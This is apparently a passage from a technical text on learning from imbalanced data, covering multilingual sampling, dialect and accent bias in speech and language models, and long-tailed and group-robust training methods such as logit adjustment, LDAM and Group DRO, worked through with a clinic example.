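Kandpal and colleagues were too pessimistic when they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer rare questions well. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 72% of questions correctly in November 2025 without searching the web, compared with 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier that year.

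Searching helps even more, as Kandpal and colleagues also found. On the original SimpleQA, GPT-4o scored 38% from memory and 90% with web search. With search, the model needs only one good document instead of thousands. But search can't supply a fact that nobody has written down, and it does little for a speaker whose words the model has misrecognized.

Gaps between languages have narrowed in the largest models. On a translated exam, GPT-4o got about 60% right in Yoruba and 85% in French, while GPT-5 got about 80% in Yoruba and 90% in French. Small models, which organisations with little money are more likely to run, remain far behind in languages such as Yoruba, as Soualhi's tests showed.

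### How often to show each language

A developer who can't get more text can still choose how often the model sees what there is. A common rule gives language l the share

share_l = n_l^a / Σ n_k^a

where n_l is the amount of text in that language, the sum runs over all languages, and the exponent a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1, every language gets its natural share, and at a = 0 all get the same. Google used 0.3 for its multilingual model mT5.

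Three hypothetical languages have 1,000 billion, 10 billion and 0.1 billion tokens of text, and a training run reads 500 billion tokens. The table shows each language's share of the run and, in brackets, how many times the model reads all of that language's text.

| Exponent a | Large language | Medium language | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% (0.5 times) | 1.0% (0.5 times) | 0.01% (0.5 times) |
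| 0.5 | 90.1% (0.45 times) | 9.0% (4.5 times) | 0.9% (45 times) |
| 0.3 | 76.1% (0.4 times) | 19.1% (10 times) | 4.8% (240 times) |
| 0 | 33.3% (0.2 times) | 33.3% (17 times) | 33.3% (1,667 times) |

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that reading the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as reading new text, and that the benefit fades after that. At 240 readings, the model is mostly memorising particular sentences, and the large language's share has fallen by almost a quarter to make room for the repeats. A developer could instead cap every language at four readings, which would give the small language 0.08% of the training run, about eight times its natural share, and the medium one 8%.

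The formula by Rolf and colleagues for a small group's best share of the data has the same form, with an exponent of 1/(p + 1), or 0.5 when p = 1. But it uses the group's share of the people the model will serve, which can differ greatly from the share of the text used in the sampling rule. If speakers of the small language make up 1% of users, the formula at p = 1 gives them about 9% of the data. That is 46 billion tokens, so the model would have to train on all the available text in the language 457 times. No sampling rate is enough for such a language, and the developer needs to draw on other languages or find new text.

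### Help from related languages

Languages have much in common, and the term in the error law that shrinks with data from any group represents what they share. To measure this overlap, Longpre and colleagues (2025) used 774 training runs, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, to estimate how much training on each of 38 languages helped each of the others. Languages from the same family that use the same script helped each other most. Norwegian gained mainly from Swedish and German, and Malay from Indonesian.

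Adding languages can also lower a model's performance, because they compete for the same parameters. By one estimate, a developer who doubles the number of languages can keep performance level by making the model 1.18 times as large and using 1.66 times as much data in total. Each language then needs 17% less data than before, because the model can apply what it learns from one language to others. These figures are averages, and a language without close relatives on the web, such as Basque, benefits less.

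Speech recognition models can learn languages with little data by borrowing from what they learn from other speech. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no earlier system covered. Meta first trained a network on millions of hours of speech without transcripts, which taught it the sounds of speech in general, and then on a much smaller amount of transcribed speech. Users can add another language by giving the system a few recordings with transcripts. *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Washington, takes a similar approach on a smaller scale, fine-tuning two earlier multilingual models on five endangered languages.

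The largest Omnilingual model got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of its languages. At a 10% character error rate, about four in ten five-letter words would contain a mistake if the errors were spread evenly. The test recordings may also be easier to transcribe than speech in real use, because for many small languages the available recordings are of people reading aloud, often from the New Testament.

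Some of the data had to come from new recordings. Meta worked with local partners who paid native speakers, and published speech in about 350 languages for which little had been available. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has built text collections for African languages with their speakers, and a project called African Next Voices recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. Speakers can choose the topics in such projects, so the text covers farming or medicine and not just scripture. Te Hiku Media controls who may use its Māori recordings and has kept them from outside companies. Developers also fill gaps with machine translations of English text, which have the same drawbacks as other generated examples.

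### Too little speech, or learned prejudice

A model can serve speakers of a dialect badly because it was trained on too little of the dialect to interpret it correctly. It can also interpret the words correctly but link the dialect with stupidity or crime because it was trained on text by prejudiced people. More data should help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from five large companies and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for White Americans. A gap remained when speakers from both groups said the same phrases, and differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain that remaining gap.

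In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, University of Washington linguists Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran four commercial speech recognisers on recordings of African American, White, Chicano and Yakama (Native American) speakers from the Pacific Northwest, and compared the errors with eleven features of pronunciation. Errors were associated with differences in vowels, such as whether a speaker pronounces "cot" and "caught" alike, as many people in the region do. This link was strongest for African American speakers in all four systems. Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation is a bigger source of the racial bias than words or grammar.

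A similar problem occurs with Appalachian English. The Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026) describes a test of a speech recogniser on people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading aloud. The recogniser identified the Tennesseans' vowels less accurately, and a known regional vowel shift caused half of its errors on their speech. A brief check suggested that a newer system makes the same mistakes.

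These results suggest that the systems were trained on too few examples of certain vowels, but none of the studies could count them, because the companies don't publish their training data. Koenecke doubts that more recordings will be enough. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), she calls for new model designs and continual testing across dialects and accents.

Researchers detect prejudice by keeping the content the same and changing only a clue about the speaker. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam tested systems that transcribe speech from video by pairing the same audio with different faces. Word error rates rose by up to 4.05 percentage points depending on the face. A lack of recordings in some accents can't explain the increase, because the audio didn't change.

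The text version of this test gives a language model two passages with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in a dialect, and asks about the writer. Hofmann and colleagues did this with African American English in 2024. When the models had to sentence a hypothetical murderer, they chose the death penalty for 28% of the dialect speakers and 23% of the standard English speakers. The larger models processed the dialect better but showed stronger hidden prejudice, which suggests that lack of data was not the whole problem.

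DW reports a similar finding from a more recent study of seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Kölsch. In nearly all the tests, language models stereotyped dialect speakers, describing them as uneducated or as farm workers. The bias grew when the researchers told the models that the text was in dialect. If the models had only had trouble reading the dialects, this label would have made no difference or perhaps helped, so the prejudice seems to be tied to the idea of a dialect speaker. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, November 2026) describes a Canadian study that also found that language models link English dialects with stereotypes.

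The evidence is more mixed for models that reply to speech. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used voice cloning to put the same words into several accents. When another model compared pairs of replies for quality, it preferred the reply to an Eastern European accent only 31.6% of the time, where equal treatment would give about 50%. The replies were equally polite in 88% of comparisons, so the difference lay in how helpful the advice was. But when the judge picked the best and worst replies from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The effect may be small, or depend on how the judge is asked to compare replies.

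Cloned voices might also introduce artifacts, which *VIBE* (2026) avoids by using real recordings. It ranked models by bias on two collections of accented speech, and the rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.76), though the second collection had only 24 speakers. Accent changed the models' answers most when people asked for advice and least when the models reviewed job candidates.

Model design also seems to matter. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), accent had almost no effect on Qwen2-Audio's answers, while LLaMA-Omni's varied with the speaker. The paper's explanation is that the part of Qwen2-Audio that processes sound discards much of the information about who is speaking. That would reduce prejudice but wouldn't make a rare accent easier to understand. *ACID Test* (Dutta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio models on 1,315 hours of material and found substantial gaps in basic ability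 between languages and cultures.

Suppose the clinic lets patients describe their symptoms by phone, and many group B patients speak a dialect. A speech recogniser transcribes their descriptions, and a language model rates how urgent each case is. To find out which model is causing poor results for group B, the clinic can have a person correct a sample of the transcripts and run the language model on both versions. If the ratings become more accurate with the corrected text, the recogniser's errors are the cause, and recordings of more group B speakers should help.

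If B's ratings stay too low, the clinic can have the same complaints rewritten in the standard language and compare the ratings again. If the rewritten versions are rated higher, the language model is misreading the dialect or penalising it. Asking the model to restate each complaint in plain terms can help to show which, because a correct restatement followed by a low rating suggests that the model is penalising the dialect. Someone who speaks the dialect should check the rewritten complaints, since even a small change in meaning, such as "bad" for "very bad", could alter the urgency.

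## Training methods for rare classes

Once its dataset is final, the clinic can still change how the model learns from it. Most training methods for long-tailed data aim to help rare classes, such as hernia among chest X-ray findings. They use the number of examples in each class but not which people the examples come from. To compare the formulas, we can use two classes with 4,900 and 100 examples, the sizes of the clinic's two cells of ill patients.

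### Resampling

The simplest method changes how often the model sees each class during training. As with the sampling of languages, a class with n_j examples gets a share proportional to n_j^a. If the rarer of two classes makes up 2% of the data, it supplies 2% of the examples the model sees at a = 1, 12.5% at a = 0.5, and half at a = 0.

The last setting, class-balanced sampling, stops the common class from dominating the average loss. But one pass of 5,000 draws uses each rare example 25 times on average and skips about 60% of the common ones. A large network can memorise the repeated examples, as the Waterbirds experiments above suggest. Repeating a photo also repeats its background, so if all the photos of a rare bird show the same branch, the model sees that branch again and again. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which class-balanced sampling gave better features than ordinary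 sampling when the images were closely related to their labels, and worse ones when they weren't. One remedy is to paste the rare object onto pictures from common classes, which varies the background. This would be risky for scans, where the surrounding tissue can be part of the evidence.

### Inverse-frequency weights

A developer can instead leave the sampling alone and multiply each example's loss by a weight:

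w_j = 1 / n_j

An error on the rare class then counts 49 times as much as an error on the common one. Averaged over many batches, this weighting has the same effect as class-balanced sampling, but individual training steps vary more. About a quarter of random batches of 64 contain no rare example. In the rest, one odd scan from the rare class can largely determine the step because of its high weight.

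In the doctoral thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) found that when rare classes were given higher weights, training tended to stop at a saddle point of their loss, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The model then did poorly on new examples of those classes. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, helped training to escape the saddle point and significantly improved accuracy on the rare classes. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues showed that weighting also loses much of its effect in a network large enough to fit every training example.

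### Effective-number weights

A weight of 49 may be too large, because the 4,900th example of a class usually adds less than the 100th. In 2019, Cui and colleagues proposed counting only the examples that add something new. Suppose a class contains N kinds of example, all equally common. The expected number of different kinds among n examples is

E_n = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1) / N

and the weight of the class is 1 / E_n. At β = 0.999, which corresponds to 1,000 kinds, the common class has an effective number of 993 and the rare class 95. An error on the rare class therefore counts about 10 times as much.

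| β | Kinds assumed | Effective number, 4,900 examples | Effective number, 100 examples | Weight of rare class relative to common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 993 | 95 | 10.4 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 3,874 | 99.5 | 38.9 |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | 4,900 | 100 | 49 |

The weight depends heavily on β, which should reflect how many kinds of example a class contains, and nobody knows how many kinds of hernia X-ray exist. Developers usually try several values of β and use one for all classes, although a more varied class should have a higher value. Some kinds within a class are usually more common than others, so large classes probably keep supplying new kinds after the formula has levelled off.

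### Larger margins

A margin is the amount by which the correct class's score must beat the others before the loss becomes small. The label-distribution-aware margin loss, or LDAM, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2019, demands larger margins for rare classes. With z for the scores and y for the correct class, the loss is

−log [ e^(z_y − Δ_y) / ( e^(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ e^(z_j) ) ], where Δ_j = C / n_j^(1/4)

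The sum runs over the wrong classes, and the developer sets the constant C. The rare class's margin is 49^(1/4), or about 2.6, times the common class's, so if the rare margin is 0.5, the common one is 0.19.

The fourth root comes from a bound on each class's error on new data, which is roughly proportional to 1/(Δ_j √n_j), where Δ_j is the class's margin and n_j is its number of training examples. Moving the boundary between two classes increases one margin and reduces the other by the same amount, so their sum is fixed. The sum of the two bounds is then smallest when each margin is proportional to n_j^(−1/4).

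A network could meet any margin by making all its scores larger, so implementations fix the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. Even then, a margin only pushes the boundary away from the rare examples in the training set. If those few examples are unrepresentative or mislabelled, the margin adds room in the wrong place.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment, from a paper that Menon and colleagues published at a 2021 conference, corrects the scores directly. A logit is a model's score before the final step that turns it into a probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given image x is proportional to P(x | y) P(y), where P(y) is how common the class is. A model trained on long-tailed data learns both factors. Dividing by P(y) removes the second one, and on the logarithmic scale of logits this becomes a subtraction:

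adjusted z_y = z_y − τ log P(y)

The correction is exact in theory when τ = 1, but developers often tune τ. For classes with 4,900 and 100 examples, τ = 1 raises the rare class's score by ln 49, or about 3.9, relative to the common class's.

In the clinic, where 10% of patients are ill, the correction raises the score of the scan described earlier from 0.36 to 0.83, the score it would get if half of all patients were ill. With two classes, this has the same effect on diagnoses as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

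A developer can also make the correction during training by adding log P(j) to every class's score inside the loss. This puts the rare class at a disadvantage of 3.9, so the network learns higher scores for it to compensate. When the added term is removed after training, the higher scores remain. This usually works better than correcting the scores after training.

Both versions aim for equal accuracy on all classes, which greatly lowers overall accuracy when the real patients are as unevenly distributed as the training data. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) trained a small network from scratch on two medical collections and tested it on images in their natural proportions. Overall accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly. Mean class accuracy averages the accuracies of the classes, so it counts the rarest diagnosis as much as the most common one.

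| Training method | Chest X-rays: overall | Chest X-rays: mean class | Skin lesions: overall | Skin lesions: mean class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 41.0% | 13.6% | 75.3% | 58.1% |
| Effective-number weights | 30.9% | 17.3% | 58.9% | 55.1% |
| LDAM margins | 41.0% | 13.5% | 73.8% | 47.3% |
| Logit adjustment | 22.2% | 24.6% | 66.5% | 65.9% |

Logit adjustment gave the best mean class accuracy on both collections, but it nearly halved overall accuracy on chest X-rays. Margins alone did not help on the X-rays, and on skin lesions both margins and effective-number weights lowered even mean class accuracy, which they were meant to raise. A clinic could accept the loss in overall accuracy if the rare diagnoses are the dangerous ones, but it should first compare the errors by diagnosis.

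Luo, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing* that logit adjustment usually fails when one input can have several labels. The formula assumes that each input belongs to only one class, but an X-ray can show both an effusion and a hernia. Their alternative reserves a small set of parameters mainly for the rare classes.

### Relearning the last layer

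Two-stage training is a remedy based on the experiment by Kang and colleagues. After ordinary training, the developer freezes the features, resets the last layer and retrains it for a few passes with class-balanced sampling.

A milder version keeps the direction of each class's weights w_j and learns only one number s_j that stretches or shrinks them:

new w_j = s_j w_j

This leaves far less to learn from a handful of rare images. On ImageNet-LT, it reached 29.3% accuracy on the rarest classes, compared with 26.1% for the full retraining.

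Two-stage training takes little compute and is easy to undo, so it is a good check for any existing model. But it can't separate two diagnoses if the frozen features represent them the same way, which happens when the first stage had too few examples of a class for the model to learn what distinguishes it.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare these methods on ImageNet-LT and on iNaturalist 2018, which has 437,500 photos of 8,142 species, with 2 to 1,000 photos per species. ImageNet-LT's imbalance is artificial, while iNaturalist's reflects how often people photograph each species. Both test sets have the same number of images for every class. As before, frequent classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20. The "all" columns in the table also include the classes in between.

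| Method | ImageNet-LT: frequent | ImageNet-LT: rare | ImageNet-LT: all | iNaturalist: frequent | iNaturalist: rare | iNaturalist: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer retrained, 2019 | 58.8% | 26.1% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| LiVT, 2023 | 73.6% | 41.0% | 60.9% | 78.9% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| LIFT, 2023 | 81.3% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 74.0% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Three merged models, 2025 | 82.2% | 75.0% | 79.6% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
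| LIFT+, 2025 | 81.0% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 75.4% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| CUE, 2026 | 80.3% | 73.0% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 81.7% | 79.6% |
| VICAL, 2026 | – | – | – | 75.5% | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first two methods and *VICAL* (2026) start without a pretrained model, while the others fine-tune one. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) present LIFT in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, and Shi, Wei and Li (2025) present its successor in *LIFT+*. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe the merged models in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent fine-tuning method in *CUE*.

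Pretraining brought the largest jump in accuracy on ImageNet-LT's rare classes, from 41% to 73%. Progress has been slow since then, and the highest overall figures in the table date from 2025. Small differences between the fine-tuned entries mean little, because LIFT and LIFT+ average their scores over five crops of each test image, which adds about 1.3 points on ImageNet-LT, and the merged entry runs three networks. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports beating earlier methods by 1.4 points on ImageNet-LT's rare classes and 0.9 on iNaturalist's.

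On iNaturalist, several methods now do worse on frequent species than on rare ones. LIFT is 8 points worse on the frequent species, so its correction for class frequency seems to overshoot on this dataset.

### Why light fine-tuning leads

Most of the fine-tuned entries start from CLIP, which can classify photos without further training by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On ImageNet-LT, this gives 69.2% accuracy on frequent classes and 67.7% on rare ones. The two figures are close because CLIP was not trained on ImageNet-LT's imbalanced data.

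Careless fine-tuning destroys this balance. LIFT freezes CLIP's image network and trains small added modules with about 0.6 million parameters, under 1% of the network's size, for about ten passes over the data. Shi and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Parts in use | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer, average loss | 82.6% | 56.7% | 13.8% |
| Plus small trainable modules | 84.7% | 66.3% | 33.7% |
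| Plus logit adjustment | 79.7% | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| Plus last layer started from class names | 80.2% | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Plus averaging over five crops | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% |

Logit adjustment made the largest difference to the rare classes, so the older methods still matter with pretrained models. The method in the fourth row sets the last layer's initial weights to CLIP's features for the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The weights for a class with five photos then start from what CLIP learned about the class name in pretraining. If they started at random, the model would have to learn them entirely from the five photos.

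Shi and colleagues then compared different amounts of fine-tuning, using logit adjustment and the same starting point each time.

| What training changes | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Last layer only | 77.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| All parameters | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% |
| Small modules and last layer | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% |

Changing all the parameters gave the best results on frequent classes but left the rare ones 14 points worse than no training at all. The reason lies in an assumption behind logit adjustment. With P_train and P_test for the probabilities in the training and test data, and a balanced test set,

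P_train(y | x) ∝ P_test(y | x) × P_train(y) × ζ_y, where ζ_y = P_train(x | y) / P_test(x | y)

Logit adjustment removes P_train(y) and assumes that ζ_y is 1, meaning that a class's training images and test images look alike to the model. Full fine-tuning can break this assumption by pulling the five training photos of a rare class into a tight cluster that new photos fall outside, so the model underestimates how well the new photos fit the class. Shi and colleagues saw this when they measured the distance between images and the average of their class. For rare classes, the distances differed between training and test images after full fine-tuning but matched after light fine-tuning.

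Keeping the number of trained parameters small seems to matter more than which ones are trained. Training an arbitrarily chosen 0.1% to 2% of CLIP's existing parameters gave almost the same accuracy on rare classes as the added modules did. Training larger shares tended to give worse results, even after a search for the best learning rate.

Even light fine-tuning can make a pretrained model worse on rare classes. On a long-tailed set of small photos, *CUE* found that it turned many of CLIP's correct answers on these classes into errors, mostly by confusing a class with a related one. Ordinary training gives each photo one correct class and treats every other class as equally wrong. CUE also marks the classes that CLIP or a language model rates as most similar as partly correct, which raised accuracy on the rare classes of that set from 74.3% to 82.0%. Choosing the extra classes at random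 removed nearly all of the gain. On ImageNet-LT, the gain was only 1.5 points. The method needs care in a clinic, because two similar-looking lesions may require very different treatment.

### What a pretrained model brings with it

The web data used to train CLIP is also long-tailed, and light fine-tuning preserves the resulting bias because it leaves most parameters unchanged. Chen, Qin and colleagues call this parameter imbalance. They couldn't inspect CLIP's training data, so they estimated its bias toward each class from its predictions on a balanced set of images. On a benchmark of scene photos, the fine-tuned model did worst on classes that were rare in the fine-tuning data and that CLIP was also biased against. Logit adjustment corrected the imbalance in the fine-tuning data but lowered accuracy on classes that were common in that data and that CLIP was biased against.

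Adding CLIP's estimated preferences to the adjustment during training gave 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, the same as ordinary logit adjustment. Logit adjustment barely changes the features. When Chen, Qin and colleagues classified each rare-class photo by its nearest neighbours in feature space, accuracy was 66.1% with the average loss and 66.4% with logit adjustment. Most of the benefit comes from the last layer, which can't add information that the frozen features lack.

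Combining CLIP with two similar models trained on different web collections raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT's rare classes from 71.5% with CLIP alone to 75.0%. The models had learned to use different features of the same class. For example, one recognised a breed of dog by its head and another by its body. Running all three models triples the computation, and combining them can't help with anything that is scarce in all three collections.

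Rangwani argues that results based on CLIP aren't real progress on long-tailed learning, because CLIP's training data already included plenty of examples of the "rare" classes. This is a fair criticism of results on ImageNet-LT, whose rare classes are ordinary things with most of their photos removed. It applies less to iNaturalist, where CLIP identifies only about 4% of species before fine-tuning and about 80% after. A developer with a rare class can benefit from a pretrained model's knowledge of it, wherever that knowledge came from.

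Medical images test that condition. Chen and Su applied light fine-tuning and logit adjustment to CLIP on the same two collections as before. On skin lesions, mean class accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 65.9% for the small network trained from scratch. On chest X-rays it was 20.8%, compared with 24.6% for the small network, probably because X-rays look so unlike the web photos CLIP learned from. Features from the network's second-to-last layer did somewhat better on the rarest findings (14.2% against 11.3%), perhaps because they are less specialised for matching images to captions. The clinic should therefore compare any pretrained model with a small one trained on its own scans, and also try a model pretrained on medical images.

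### Rare groups inside common classes

A class weight depends only on the size of the class. In the clinic, 5,000 patients are ill and 45,000 are healthy, so inverse-frequency weights count each ill patient 9 times as much as each healthy one. The 4,900 ill patients in group A and the 100 in group B all get the same weight, so B still has only 2% of the weight within the "ill" class. If the illness looks different in the two groups, the training loss still depends far more on recognizing it in A.

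Class weights can reduce a small group's influence on training. Of the Fitzpatrick17k images counted earlier, 2,158 show malignant lesions, 674 psoriasis and 532 eczema. Weights that give the three classes equal influence would roughly halve the weight of each malignant image, including the 60 of type VI skin, one of the smallest and most important cells in the table. LDAM would also give the malignant class the smallest margin, and logit adjustment would lower its scores.

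Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, tested how training methods for rare classes affect different groups of people. One task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, with authors grouped as Black or White. They built training sets in which 80% of the happy tweets came from Black authors and 80% of the sad ones from White authors, and varied how rare sad tweets were. The table shows results for the setting where 90% of the tweets were happy. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of tweets recognised, calculated separately for happy and sad tweets and then averaged. The F-score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two classes, and higher is better.

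| Training method | F-score | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| LDAM with class weights | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| LDAM with a weight for each cell | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| LDAM with a penalty on group differences | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| LDAM with an adversary | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Class weights gave the best F-score and the largest gap. The third method applies the effective-number formula to each combination of class and group, with β = 0.9999. In the clinic, this would count an ill B patient about 39 times as much as an ill A patient. The penalty in the fourth row increases the loss when the model gives the two groups different average scores. The adversary is a second network that learns to predict the author's group from the features, while the main network learns features that make this prediction difficult. These three methods roughly halved the gap, and only the penalty lowered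 the F-score.

The proportions of the data may explain why class weights widened the gap. Suppose the words of a tweet give no evidence of its mood, but the model can infer the author's group from the dialect. Without weights, the odds that the tweet is happy are 36 to 1 for a Black author and 2.25 to 1 for a White author, so the model predicts "happy" for both. Weights that balance the classes remove the general preference for the common class, which changes these odds to 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The model then predicts "happy" for Black authors and "sad" for White authors, based only on dialect.

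This explanation doesn't apply directly to the clinic, where the illness is equally common in both groups. There, class methods would mostly raise the scores of ill patients in both groups. But in real data, classes and groups are often linked. The second task was to tell surgeons from nurses by their short biographies. About 90% of the surgeons were men and about 90% of the nurses were women, and the methods that considered only classes were again among the least fair.

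Both tasks had only two classes and two groups, and the networks are now old. Newer work mostly leaves the question open. The benchmarks for LIFT, CUE and the merged models contain objects, scenes and species, and Chen and Su report their medical results by diagnosis, so none of these results show which patients benefited. A pretrained model that is biased against rare classes may also be biased against common diseases as they appear on darker skin, but the estimates by Chen, Qin and colleagues cover whole classes, so they couldn't detect this.

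A clinic that tries a training method for rare classes should compare group B's miss rate before and after at the same false alarm rate, and compute B's AUROC both times. If B's miss rate falls from 40% to 25% but the model also flags more of the healthy patients and the AUROC stays the same, the model ranks B's patients no better than before, and the clinic could have gotten the same result by lowering the threshold.

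## Training for the worst-served group

Class methods can leave group B as badly served as before because they don't use group membership. Other methods use group labels, or guesses at them, to train for whichever group has the highest error. Researchers usually treat each cell as a group, so the clinic has four groups: 44,100 healthy and 4,900 ill patients from A, and 900 healthy and 100 ill patients from B.

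### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa and other researchers introduced it in 2019. The maximum is awkward to minimise directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. The algorithm therefore gives each group a weight β_g, with the weights adding up to 1. It moves weight towards groups with high losses while it lowers the weighted sum Σ β_g L_g. The solution is the same, because the largest possible weighted sum puts all the weight on the worst group.

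Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, set out the steps. The computer draws a group at random, draws an example from it, and makes two updates:

β_g ← β_g × exp(η × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1

θ ← θ − step size × β_g × slope of the loss

The constant η sets how quickly the group weights change. In the earlier example with a single setting t, the losses are t² for A and (1 − t)² for B, and average-loss training ended at t = 0.02. Suppose Group DRO starts there with equal weights for the two groups, η = 1 and a step size of 0.2, and updates both groups at every step.

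In the first step, B's loss of 0.96 multiplies its weight by e^0.96, or 2.61, while A's weight hardly changes. After rescaling, B's weight is 0.72. The slope of the weighted loss is 2(t − β_B), or −1.41, so t rises by 0.28.

| Step | t before | A's loss | B's loss | B's new weight | t after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
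| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

At the start of step 3 the two losses are equal, which is the best possible result for the worst group. But B still has a large weight from its earlier losses, so t overshoots. A then has the higher loss, so its weight rises again, and after more steps t settles at 0.5, as it would with equal numbers of A and B patients.

Equal weights would also give t = 0.5 here, but the two methods differ when one group is harder. If B had an extra loss of 0.2 that no value of t could remove, equal weights would leave losses of 0.25 for A and 0.45 for B. Group DRO would move t to 0.6, where both losses are 0.36. If that extra loss comes from noise, a new measurement would help B without harming A.

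### Why discarding data can help

Subsampling discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. The clinic would keep 400 of its 50,000 patients. This often works, although it looks like a bad idea under the error law.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain this for linear classifiers that fit every training example. Training pushes such a classifier towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. When each example is a single number, that boundary is halfway between the highest value in the lower class and the lowest value in the upper class.

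Suppose the lower class has 4,900 examples centred on −3 and the upper class has 100 centred on 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of 4,900 values typically lies about 3.5 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.3. The examples nearest the other class are therefore at about 0.53 and 0.67, and the boundary halfway between them is at 0.60, too close to the rare class. It misclassifies 0.8% of new cases in the rare class and 0.02% in the common one. With 100 examples of each class, the boundary is typically near 0 and both error rates are 0.13%.

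If the values were instead spread evenly between fixed limits, both samples would reach nearly to those limits, and discarding data would make no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups within classes, where the imbalance tilts the boundary as well as shifting it. A clinic could correct the shift by changing the threshold, but not the tilt.

The same picture shows why example weights lose their effect in a model that fits all its training data. The boundary depends only on the positions of the nearest examples, which weighting doesn't change. Subsampling can move the boundary because it removes some of those examples.

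### Refitting only the last layer

Subsampling leaves very little data for learning features. Last-layer retraining, the second stage of the two-stage method for rare classes, avoids this because the features still come from all the data. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced a version for groups in 2022. In the clinic's case, it would refit the last layer on a small set of held-out patients, with equal weight for each of the four groups. This works when the network has learned the right features through ordinary training but relies on them too little, as when a Waterbirds network can detect the bird but mostly uses the background.

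The patients used for refitting should be new to the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, kept one network's features fixed and refitted the last layer on different data. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% after refitting on training images and 92.5% after refitting on held-out images. On the celebrity photos, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. A network that has memorised its rare training images can separate them by accidental details, so refitting on them does little to help the last layer classify new images. The held-out Waterbirds set also has more images of the rarest kind than the training set, which probably explains part of the difference. The clinic would have to divide its 100 ill B patients between learning the features, refitting, choosing the settings and testing.

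Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use the group-labelled examples only as a target. They train a network on 90% of the training data and refit the last layer on the other 10%, which needs no group labels. For each example i in that 10%, they calculate how a slightly higher weight would change the loss on the target set:

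influence of i = −(slope of the target loss) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on i)

H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current solution. The method gives more weight to examples that would lower the loss of badly served groups, refits the last layer, and repeats this 50 to 100 times. When Qiao and colleagues gave wrong class labels to up to 40% of the reweighted examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because mislabelled examples from rare groups ended up with weights near zero. The method could suit a clinic that has many doubtful diagnoses and a small set that doctors have checked.

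### Simple balancing against elaborate methods

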